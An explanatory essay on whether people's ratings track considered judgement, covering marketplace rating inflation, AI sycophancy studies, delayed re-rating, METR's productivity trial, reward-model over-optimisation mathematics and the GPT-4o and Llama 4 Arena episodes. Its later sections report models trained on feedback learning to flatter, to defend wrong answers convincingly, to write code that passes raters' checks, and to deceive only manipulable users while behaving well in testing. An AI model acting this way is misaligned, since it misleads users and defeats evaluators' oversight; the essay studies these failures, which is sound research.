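In the early 1980s, Pepsi was beating Coca-Cola in blind taste tests, and Coca-Cola developed a sweeter formula that beat Pepsi in those tests. The company tested it on nearly 200,000 people, and a majority preferred it to the original. In April 1985, Coca-Cola replaced the original with the new formula. Thousands of people complained, and the company brought the original back within three months.

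A popular explanation, from Malcolm Gladwell's *Blink* (2005), is that the testers offered people only sips. A very sweet drink can be pleasant for one mouthful but too much for a whole can. If so, most tasters made the same mistake of judging the drink too soon.

But the sip test can't explain much of the anger, because many people were upset about losing the old drink rather than disappointed by a can of the new one. Gay Mullins, who led the best-known protest group, reportedly either preferred the new drink in blind tests or couldn't tell the two apart. The tasters had said which drink they liked better, but the company needed to know how they would feel if it took the old one away. Robert Schindler argued in 1992 that Coca-Cola's group discussions, unlike its individual interviews, had given some warning of this resentment because hostile participants could win over the others. People's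 reactions in 1985 also depended on hearing how others had reacted.

### Praise in public

People can know how good something was and still not say so in their rating. In *Reputation Inflation*, Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers and rate them publicly on a five-star scale. They report that the average public rating rose by about one star over roughly a decade and ended close to the maximum.

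Better work by the freelancers doesn't seem to fully explain the rise in public ratings. The marketplace had also begun asking employers for private ratings, which freelancers couldn't see, and these fell slightly while the public ones continued to rise. The wording of written reviews also improved much less than the star ratings.

The researchers think employers inflate public ratings because a bad one can keep a freelancer from getting future work, and may bring complaints or retaliation. If most employers do this, the average rises and four stars starts to suggest a problem. An employer who thought the work was decent but not outstanding then has to give five to avoid doing harm, which raises the average and the pressure further, even if nobody becomes more generous. The marketplace later started showing employers a summary of each freelancer's private ratings, and those then began to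 rise too.

The employers gave more candid opinions about the same job when their answers were private than when they were public.

### When to trust a rating

Ratings tended to be more accurate about what raters could observe for themselves at the time. Students' ratings correlated with results in the course they were taking, and employers' private ratings recorded dissatisfaction that their public ones left out. Ratings were less accurate about benefits that arrived in a later course, about qualities that take a laboratory or medical training to detect, and when an honest answer had social consequences for the rater. The last problem should matter less for AI assistants, since telling a machine that its answer was poor presumably has no social consequences for most people, but the first two apply to much of the advice people ask assistants for.

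The lesson studies don't fit this pattern well. The physics and medical students both took their tests soon after the lesson, so a delayed benefit can't explain why one group misjudged which method taught them more and the other didn't. The students' familiarity with the method may matter more. New Coke doesn't fit well either, since people can judge taste immediately and without expertise, and the tasters had no reason to flatter anyone. They may have accurately answered a question that didn't help with the decision.

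In the hospital studies, hospitals that patients like tend to be safer, even though patients can't judge clinical quality. Ratings can be a fair guide to something raters can't see if it goes together with something they can see. A hospital that mops its floors properly probably also sterilises its instruments properly. But if managers learn that patients give higher ratings for clean floors, they can raise the hospital's ratings by moving staff from sterilising instruments to mopping floors.

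## Whether users' approval of AI answers survives later judgement

Few AI answers have a result as easy to look up as a student's grade in the next course. Researchers have instead compared people's approval of an answer with whether it was correct, how it affected them, or what they thought of it days later.

### Agreeable and confident answers

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or their interests. They used a language model to label the answers in about 15,000 human choices between two answers for features such as truthfulness, tone and agreement with the user. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, although people also tended to prefer truthful answers. In a separate test, people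 chose between two replies to someone with a common misconception, a correct one and a persuasive one that endorsed the misconception. They usually chose the correct reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

Confident wording has a similar effect. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models answer in a more or less assertive tone. When the wording was more assertive, paid raters missed more of the factual errors that more careful annotators found.

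Both results fit the critics' account of shared error, but they depend on having a correct answer to compare with. People also ask assistants about quarrels, careers and relationships, and those questions often have no correct answer.

### Taking the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models from 2024 and 2025 sided with the user. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

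Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, because it matches the average gap across the three sets (48, 51 and 47) and because a percentage increase can't be calculated for the forum posts, where the human rate was zero. The researchers had selected forum posts that people condemned, so the 48-point gap on ordinary advice requests is the fairer comparison.

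That gap covers only answers that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. The median model gave such an answer to 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. In a preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted the remaining answers in other ways and report that models still endorsed users' actions far more often than people did.

The researchers then ran three experiments to test how people judge affirming answers and how those answers affect them. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to affirm them or to disapprove.

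People who discussed their own conflict with the affirming chatbot were afterwards more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated the chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher for quality, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

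The difference in quality ratings is modest. Judging from the paper's margin of error, a random participant who had the affirming chatbot would give a higher rating than one who had the disapproving chatbot about 59% of the time. The 0.46-point difference was an increase of about 9%, so the disapproving chatbot must still have averaged around 5 out of 7. But most raters share this tendency to rate affirmation higher, so collecting more ratings wouldn't remove it.

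Participants mostly didn't notice that the chatbot was flattering them. They called the affirming version "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. Stanford University (2026), where several of the researchers work, suggests this is because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When one user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to be unemployed to a girlfriend for two years, the model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Each participant also saw only one version. Someone comparing the two might have noticed that the affirming one, unlike the disapproving one, typically said little about the other person's point of view.

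The preference for flattery is harder to interpret because of what the flattering chatbot was compared with. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The second chatbot therefore judged users to be in the wrong even when they had behaved well, as some of the 800 presumably had in the conflicts they described. Those users had good reason to rate the affirming chatbot higher. The experiments with imagined disputes avoid this problem because Reddit users had blamed the person in each dispute. Affirming replies still scored higher for quality, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other, but participants had no relationship of their own at stake.

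The researchers didn't include a neutral chatbot, and they say people often took neutral replies as approval. A frank but sympathetic chatbot might have scored as well as the flattering one, or better. The experiments show that people rate approval above condemnation, but a developer could reduce flattery without making a chatbot condemn its users.

Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, questioned the human baseline in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and her colleagues agree that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, because many users see AI as a neutral outsider. They say it is an open question whether people close to the user would side with the user more or less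 often than strangers do.

The experiments also don't measure considered judgement. Someone who decides against apologising may be glad of it a year later, but the researchers didn't follow anyone for that long. At the end of the live experiment, they told participants that the chatbot's stance was assigned in advance and wasn't a real verdict, but they had collected all the ratings by then. Asking participants to rate the answers again once they knew this would have been a simple test of whether their approval survived.

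### Thumbs-up in conversations with Claude

Researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators studied approval in ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They looked at disempowerment, their term for when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what a person values, the researchers mostly measured the risk of disempowerment rather than whether it occurred. In some risky conversations, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that the government was spying on him. In others, it called a user's partner a narcissist, or wrote messages to a romantic interest that the user sent word for word.

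Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by level of risk to the user. Severe risks were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The evidence on approval comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions. The researchers also found a consistent pattern across subjects, so the difference isn't simply due to people who talk about relationships rating more generously than people who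 write software.

In the few conversations where the harm had apparently already happened, ratings differed by the type of harm. Some users had adopted a false belief, and many of them acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most still held the belief at the end of the conversation, and these conversations received more thumbs-up than average. Other users had sent a message the assistant wrote for them and later told it they regretted doing so, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Conversations where users had acted against their own values received far fewer thumbs-up than average.

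We would expect this if ratings reflect only what the user knows at the time. The man with the bakery plan is in the first group until someone tells him about the rent. But the second result is partly circular, because the researchers identified many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret, and a user who has just written that he regrets following the assistant's advice will press thumbs-down. The result shows that people lower their ratings when they discover a mistake, but not how often they discover one. Users who regret a message may never return to say so.

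Users could also give an above-average share of thumbs-up without being mistaken. They rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same request. People who confide in an assistant may like it more to begin with, which would lead them both to rate it higher and to delegate more to it. Most users never rate a conversation, and those who do may not be typical.

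The labels are uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.5 sorted each conversation into one of four levels, from none to severe, and over 95% of its labels fell within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient because it counts mild and moderate as a match, and the comparison of thumbs-up rates depends on the boundary between those two levels.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model, which they call a preference model, would favour disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained this model to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so its scores reflected more than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers wrote 360 requests designed to elicit disempowering answers, such as asking the assistant to settle a moral question for the user, and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another Claude model marked which answers were disempowering. For each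 request, the researchers then selected the answer that the reward model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these answers.

If a reward model scores one kind of answer higher than others, that kind will make up more of its picks as it gets more answers to choose from. For example, if half of all answers are disempowering and a reward model always scores them highest, the chance that it picks one is 50% with one answer to choose from, 75% with two and 94% with four. The real reward model's share of disempowering picks hardly changed as the number of answers grew. It therefore didn't favour such answers, as users who pressed thumbs-up seemed to, but it also didn't steer the assistant away from them. The requests were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary conversations.

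### Asking again after two days

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE to have the same person rate the same answer twice with time in between. None of the studies above did this. When someone finished a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about a practical matter such as travel, shopping or homework, the extension asked them to rate the conversation on several five-point scales. It then checked for an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, such as a booking confirmation. When one appeared, the extension showed the person the original exchange and asked whether they would now rate it differently.

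Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Most revisions were unfavourable to the AI. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a shift at least this large if there had been no real change.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
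|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Trust fell four times as often as it rose, and nobody raised a rating for clarity. Critics of ratings predict this one-sided pattern.

However, the p-values are surprisingly high for such lopsided counts. If the 29 changes in clarity were independent, the chance of their all going the same way would be about 1 in 270 million. The researchers' method, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, gives a p-value of 0.068 by its usual approximation when only four values have changed, all in the same direction. The researchers may therefore have compared one figure per participant, which would be sensible for eight people who each gave many ratings. In that case, the 29 changes could come from just four people. Only the result for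 trust is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with five independent tests there is a 23% chance that at least one will fall below it by luck.

Ratings can also fall for a statistical reason. Someone who gives an answer 5 out of 5 can lower the rating later but can't raise it. If most first ratings are near the top of the scale, random error alone will produce more falls than rises. A comparison group that rated the same answers twice without acting on them would have helped to separate this effect from the effect of acting on the answers.

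The interviews are better evidence that some revisions were corrections. One participant, an estate agent, repeated ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence. A colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed, and she lowered her rating after checking. Another followed an AI-written recipe that had looked fine but turned out to be confusing and made less food than she expected, though she hadn't rated that conversation through the extension. A third participant, who read several papers after discussing a school project, raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy.

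The study itself may have made some people more critical. The recipe user said that answering the same questions repeatedly had made her more aware of how often the AI agreed with her. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest that hindsight bias may also have played a part, since people who know how something turned out exaggerate how obvious it was beforehand. A traveller who finds that hotel prices have risen may mark down an answer that was accurate when he read it.

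Most of the conversations were about homework. Two days is enough to learn whether an explanation was right, but it takes longer to learn whether a career change was wise. Developers who train on comparisons also need to know whether ratings fall further for some kinds of answer than for others, since a uniform fall would leave the order of the answers unchanged. BITE wasn't designed to answer this. It collected ratings of one answer at a time, so it can't show whether people would later have preferred a different one.

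### Feeling faster

People's later judgements can also be wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well. METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, although the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

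Ratings of teachers and products were more accurate about things that people could observe for themselves. The programmers had observed all of their own work, but they couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. Someone who asks an assistant for advice has the same difficulty, because he may know exactly what happened after he took the advice, but to judge it he has to guess what would have happened otherwise.

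In February 2026 METR reported less clear results from a second round, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers now appeared to finish tasks 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It thought the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates.

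The programmers of 2026 may therefore be right that AI makes them faster. But the first trial shows that hindsight can be wrong, because even after weeks of experience its programmers misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. They were not necessarily wrong to like the tools, though. Most kept using the trial's AI code editor afterwards, and they may have been happy to spend more time on a task in return for less effort.

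### Wanting to be told

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings for risky conversations could reflect a lasting wish to let the assistant decide, and that deferring isn't harmful in itself. Someone who defers to an assistant, as a patient might let his doctor choose the treatment, may be acting on his own values. If he would still defer after thinking about it, his thumbs-up accurately reflects what he wants.

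In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how far people endorse their own deference to AI. They distinguish requests that leave a judgement to the AI, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", from requests for help in making it, such as asking what might affect whether the criticism was fair. For the study, 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude ran their chat histories through a tool that used a language model to sort about 140,000 messages. The tool then showed each user how often they had asked AI to tell them what to think or do, and how often they had asked it to help them work something out.

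Only 12 of the 52 users had correctly named their most frequent kind of request. As a group, they had ranked asking AI to make a decision fourth among eight kinds, but it was the most common. One user wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

After seeing the results, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and four said less than they would like. When asked to describe one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI for judgements and decisions, while seven wanted to use AI more. The researchers also asked how an assistant should respond to personal questions. Six people leaned towards being told what to do, 22 towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 24 wanted an equal balance of the two.

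These answers are closer to considered judgement than a thumbs-up, because people gave them after looking at a record of their own behaviour. They support part of the critics' case, since nearly half of the users disapproved of how much they used AI, even though each request had presumably seemed reasonable at the time. But 30 of the 52 wanted an assistant to give direction at least half the time, so a company that trained its assistant to answer every personal question with another question would ignore what most of them wanted.

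The tool may have influenced the answers. It described the two kinds of request as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would like to see themselves mainly in the first description. The researchers did try to avoid steering people by never mentioning possible harms. They don't report whether anyone kept to their resolution. The sample was also unusual, since only 52 of the 139 people who qualified for the study shared their histories.

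People's willingness to defer to AI may vary with their circumstances. One participant wrote that she tended to let AI decide when she was under stress or facing something big, but preferred to work things out for herself once life had calmed down. Her approval of a direct answer on a bad day could be sincere and still not reflect what she wants in general.

People's wish to defer to an AI assistant may also depend on how the assistant behaves. Cheng and colleagues analysed about 95,000 messages from 1,015 people in a longer-running study of sycophantic AI. Models biased towards a particular point of view led people to make more requests that left the judgement to the AI. If a developer finds that users like being told what to do, the assistant they have been using may be partly the cause.

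## What training on ratings does to the gap

A small error in ratings does little harm to someone who only reads them. It matters more in training, which searches a huge range of possible answers for the ones that score highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because raters overrate it, and the search finds both kinds.

### The best-rated of many answers

The simplest version of this search is best-of-n sampling, in which an assistant writes n answers to the same request and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

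Suppose that an answer's score is its worth plus an unrelated error, and that both follow bell curves centred on zero. Worth has a standard deviation of 2 points and error a standard deviation of 1, so scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. The highest of ten scores lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, or about 3.44 points. Because worth accounts for four fifths of the variance in scores, it contributes on average four fifths of that lead, about 2.75 points, and error contributes the other 0.69.

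| Answers to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's worth | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.44 | 2.75 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 4.49 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 5.80 | 1.45 |

The average error over all answers is zero in every row, but the winning answer's error keeps growing. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated the prize's value.

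But the winner's worth grows too. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers would be worth less than its score suggests, but on average it would still be better than the highest-scoring of 100. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if worth and error are independent and both follow bell curves, a higher score always means higher expected worth. Such random error makes selection less effective but not harmful.

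The outcome is different if the overrated answers are also bad. Suppose scores match worth exactly for 999 answers in 1,000, and worth follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining answer is flattery that is worth −2 but scores 5. The correlation between scores and worth is then about 0.98, far higher than studies have found between ratings and results for professors or products.

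With ten answers, the chance that one is the flattery is 1%, and the winner is worth 1.50 on average. With 100, the chance is about 10% and the winner is worth 2.08. With 1,000, the chance is 63%, and since the flattery nearly always wins when it is present, the winner's average worth drops to −0.07. A developer who looked only at scores would see the winner's average score rise from 1.6 to 2.7 to 4.4. Checking 50 ordinary answers by hand would probably miss the problem, because there is a 95% chance that none of them would be the flattery.

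### Where the true score peaks

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a large reward model from the InstructGPT study as the truth instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels and used the smaller models as the proxy in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

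They measured how far an assistant had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(p/q) over the trained assistant's answers, where p is the probability of an answer after training and q its probability before. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals

log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The distance d in their results is the square root of this divergence.

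The proxy score kept rising with distance, while the true score rose and then fell. With the true score set to zero at the start, these formulas fitted it well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α determines the early gain and β determines the later loss. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

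For illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.2 in the best-of-n formula. The true score is then d − 0.2d². Its slope, 1 − 0.4d, reaches zero at a distance of 2.5, where the true score peaks at 1.25. That distance corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The true score returns to zero at a distance of 5, which would require picking the best of about 200 billion answers.

For reinforcement learning, let α be 1 and β be 0.4. The slope of the true score is then 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 log d, which reaches zero when log d is 1.5, at a distance of about 4.5. The score peaks there at about 1.8 and falls back to zero at a distance of about 12. Reinforcement learning can go that far because each step starts from the result of the last one. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing distances between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moved an assistant much further for a similar gain in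 score.

With larger reward models, the true score fell less late in training. More data generally helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Making the assistant larger, from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, didn't make over-optimisation noticeably worse.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting point didn't improve the true score at any given distance from that point. It only made training settle sooner, much like stopping it early. The researchers caution that other training settings might give a different result.

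Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during training. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and fits a new reward model for each, the final true score rises by βd log k. With the coefficients above, using two stages instead of one would raise the score by about 1.2 points at a distance of 4.5. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, and the researchers expect the formula to break down when the stages become very short.

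Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score. They found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for answer length changed the results but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

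### Checking with people

In all these experiments, another AI model served as the "truth". Stiennon and colleagues had already run a similar test with human raters in 2020. They trained several summarising models against an early version of their reward model, each with a different penalty for straying, and asked people to compare the models' summaries with ones written by Reddit users.

People preferred the lightly trained models to the starting model. With more training, people's approval fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually they liked the higher-scoring summaries less. The most heavily trained model wrote nearly the same garbled complaint about every post. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended with a plea for help.

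Any rater could see that these summaries were bad. The reward model had failed to predict people's ratings, and a new round of ratings was enough to expose the failure. We therefore learn little from the experiment about errors that raters share, because new ratings would not have exposed a problem if people had liked the garbled summaries.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their study has the same limit. Their labels were correct by definition, so all the over-optimisation they measured came from the reward model failing to copy those labels. They say the mismatch between people's labels and what people intend is a further source of over-optimisation, which their experiments leave out.

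### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve, and a developer has M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence. The largest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

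√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting point brings no more benefit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to show which answers are better. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 to log M, so it justifies only slightly more training.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and smaller ones as proxies, each trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the highest true score that best-of-n sampling reached. The square root of log M fitted these peaks closely, and far better than a straight line or the square root of M. For the smallest proxies, however, it was hardly distinguishable from log M. If the peak is proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, raises it by about 40%.

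Aouad and colleagues also added noise that changed about a third of the labels. The peaks followed nearly the same pattern, which supports the defenders' view that random error averages out. The researchers didn't test errors biased in one direction. As next steps, they propose using human preferences and training an assistant instead of selecting or reweighting its answers.

### When staying close is not enough

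Two mathematical studies explain when limiting an assistant's distance from its starting point fails to prevent over-optimisation.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used small artificial worlds, such as grids that a program learns to cross, where they could calculate the true and proxy rewards exactly. They varied the worlds, the rewards and how far the proxy was from the true reward. Over-optimisation, where the true reward rose and then fell, occurred in 19.3% of the experiments.

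Their explanation is geometric. As an analogy, a woman in a fenced field wants to get as far north as she can, but her compass is off by 45 degrees, so she walks north-east. In the open field, every step still takes her further north. Then she reaches a fence that runs ten degrees south of due east. If she follows it eastwards, every 100 metres takes her 57 metres further in the direction her compass points, but also 17 metres south. Her compass is no more wrong than it was in the open field, but the fence now blocks the steps that would take her both north and in the direction it points.

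The fence stands for the limits of what a program can do. Once an assistant has made the easy improvements, it may have to give something up, such as some frankness for more warmth, to raise its score further.

Karwowski and colleagues show that stopping early can avoid the fall if the greatest possible angle between the proxy and the truth is known. Training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below its fastest possible rate multiplied by the sine of that angle. For an angle of 45 degrees, the threshold is 71% of the fastest rate. The woman would move only 57 metres in her compass direction for every 100 she walked along the fence, which is below the threshold, so she should stop when she reaches the fence.

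This rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of world, because it has to allow for the worst case and further training would often have helped. It offers no guarantee if the proxy is further from the truth than assumed. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgement, but for advice whose results take years to appear, experts may not know the answer either.

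*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether limiting KL divergence is enough to control the effects of a flawed reward. The answer depends on how rare very large errors are. If errors are light-tailed, the chance of an error falls at least exponentially as its size grows. The chance falls more slowly for heavy-tailed errors, so huge ones are rare but still possible in practice.

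Suppose the reward model gives a useless answer a score of one million, and the assistant learns to give that answer once in every 10,000 replies. This raises the average reward by 100 points, but users don't benefit. If the starting model had a one-in-a-billion chance of giving that answer, the change adds only about 0.001 to the KL divergence, so a penalty on KL divergence would barely discourage it. If errors are light-tailed, the starting probability of an error that large might instead be e^(−1,000,000). The same change would then add about 100 to the KL divergence, and a penalty could easily prevent it.

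Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are relatively common, an assistant can earn an arbitrarily high reward without becoming more useful, even if it stays arbitrarily close to its starting point. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to an answer's true worth, relaxing the penalty for moving away from the starting point keeps improving the assistant, at least when there is no limit to how good an answer can be.

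They then examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, and used a search program to look for text with extreme scores. Using the best text it found for 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding about 13 to the KL divergence. The catastrophic case therefore seems unlikely for reward models like these, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

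Yet Gao and colleagues had observed over-optimisation in reward models, which light-tailed errors alone would not produce. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be worse. Flattery would fit this pattern, because praise that raises the score can replace a warning the user needed.

### Longer, more convincing and better targeted

Researchers have found several faults in systems trained on ratings. In an early case from 2017, a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

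Language models often became wordier. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments, trained models gave very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for much of the gain in reward in three training setups. They reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF by replacing the reward model with a simple reward for length. An AI judge measured that improvement, however, and it may also have rated longer answers more highly. Some of the extra length may also have been useful, as it was for the summaries of Reddit posts.

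Training may also make mistakes harder to detect, which is more worrying. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked people to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems within a few minutes. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people approved of their answers more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models were better at defending wrong answers, for example by selecting or inventing evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

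This makes fresh ratings harder to rely on as a check. Raters noticed the garbled summaries at once, but Wen's raters became less accurate as the models they were judging changed. An estimate of raters' accuracy made before a model is trained on ratings may therefore be too high for the same raters afterwards. People with more time or better checking tools would presumably have caught more of the errors.

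In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained assistants on feedback from simulated users. The assistants learned to manipulate and deceive users to win their approval. Even when only 2% of the users could be manipulated, the assistants learned to recognise them and behaved well with the rest. A developer who tested such an assistant on typical users would see little wrong with it.

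AI models played the users, so the study shows that training on feedback can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so with real people. It also shows that a low average error is not very reassuring, because training can lead a model to exploit a weakness that affects few users or few conversations, as with the one flattering answer in 1,000.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

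OpenAI's update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes, including better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse.

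Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests and a small trial with users, known as an A/B test. The automated results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no specific test for it. The company released the model because it gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions.

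By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test that helped clear the model for release was a poor safeguard because it relied on users' approval, which had also helped shape the model in training. If people tend to overrate agreeable answers, the test would share that error. The expert testers, by contrast, compared the model with written principles and their own idea of how it should behave.

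In its first account, published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This comes close to the critics' distinction between momentary approval and considered judgement. But OpenAI changed several things at once and has not said how much weight the thumbs-up ratings had, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy those ratings caused.

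### Tuning for public votes

Companies can also over-optimise for ratings without using them as a training reward, by using them to choose which model to release. The comparison site Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, and a high rank is valuable publicity.

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on Arena. Meta earned this rank with an experimental version adapted for conversation, which differed from the version the public could download. The experimental version's answers tended to be long, cheerful and full of emojis. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The public version ranked about 32nd when Arena tested it.

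The two versions may have differed in other ways, and many voters may really have wanted the chattier one. But the difference in rank was large for two versions of the same model, and the experimental version's rank was a poor guide to what people would get from the public one.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately on Arena and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

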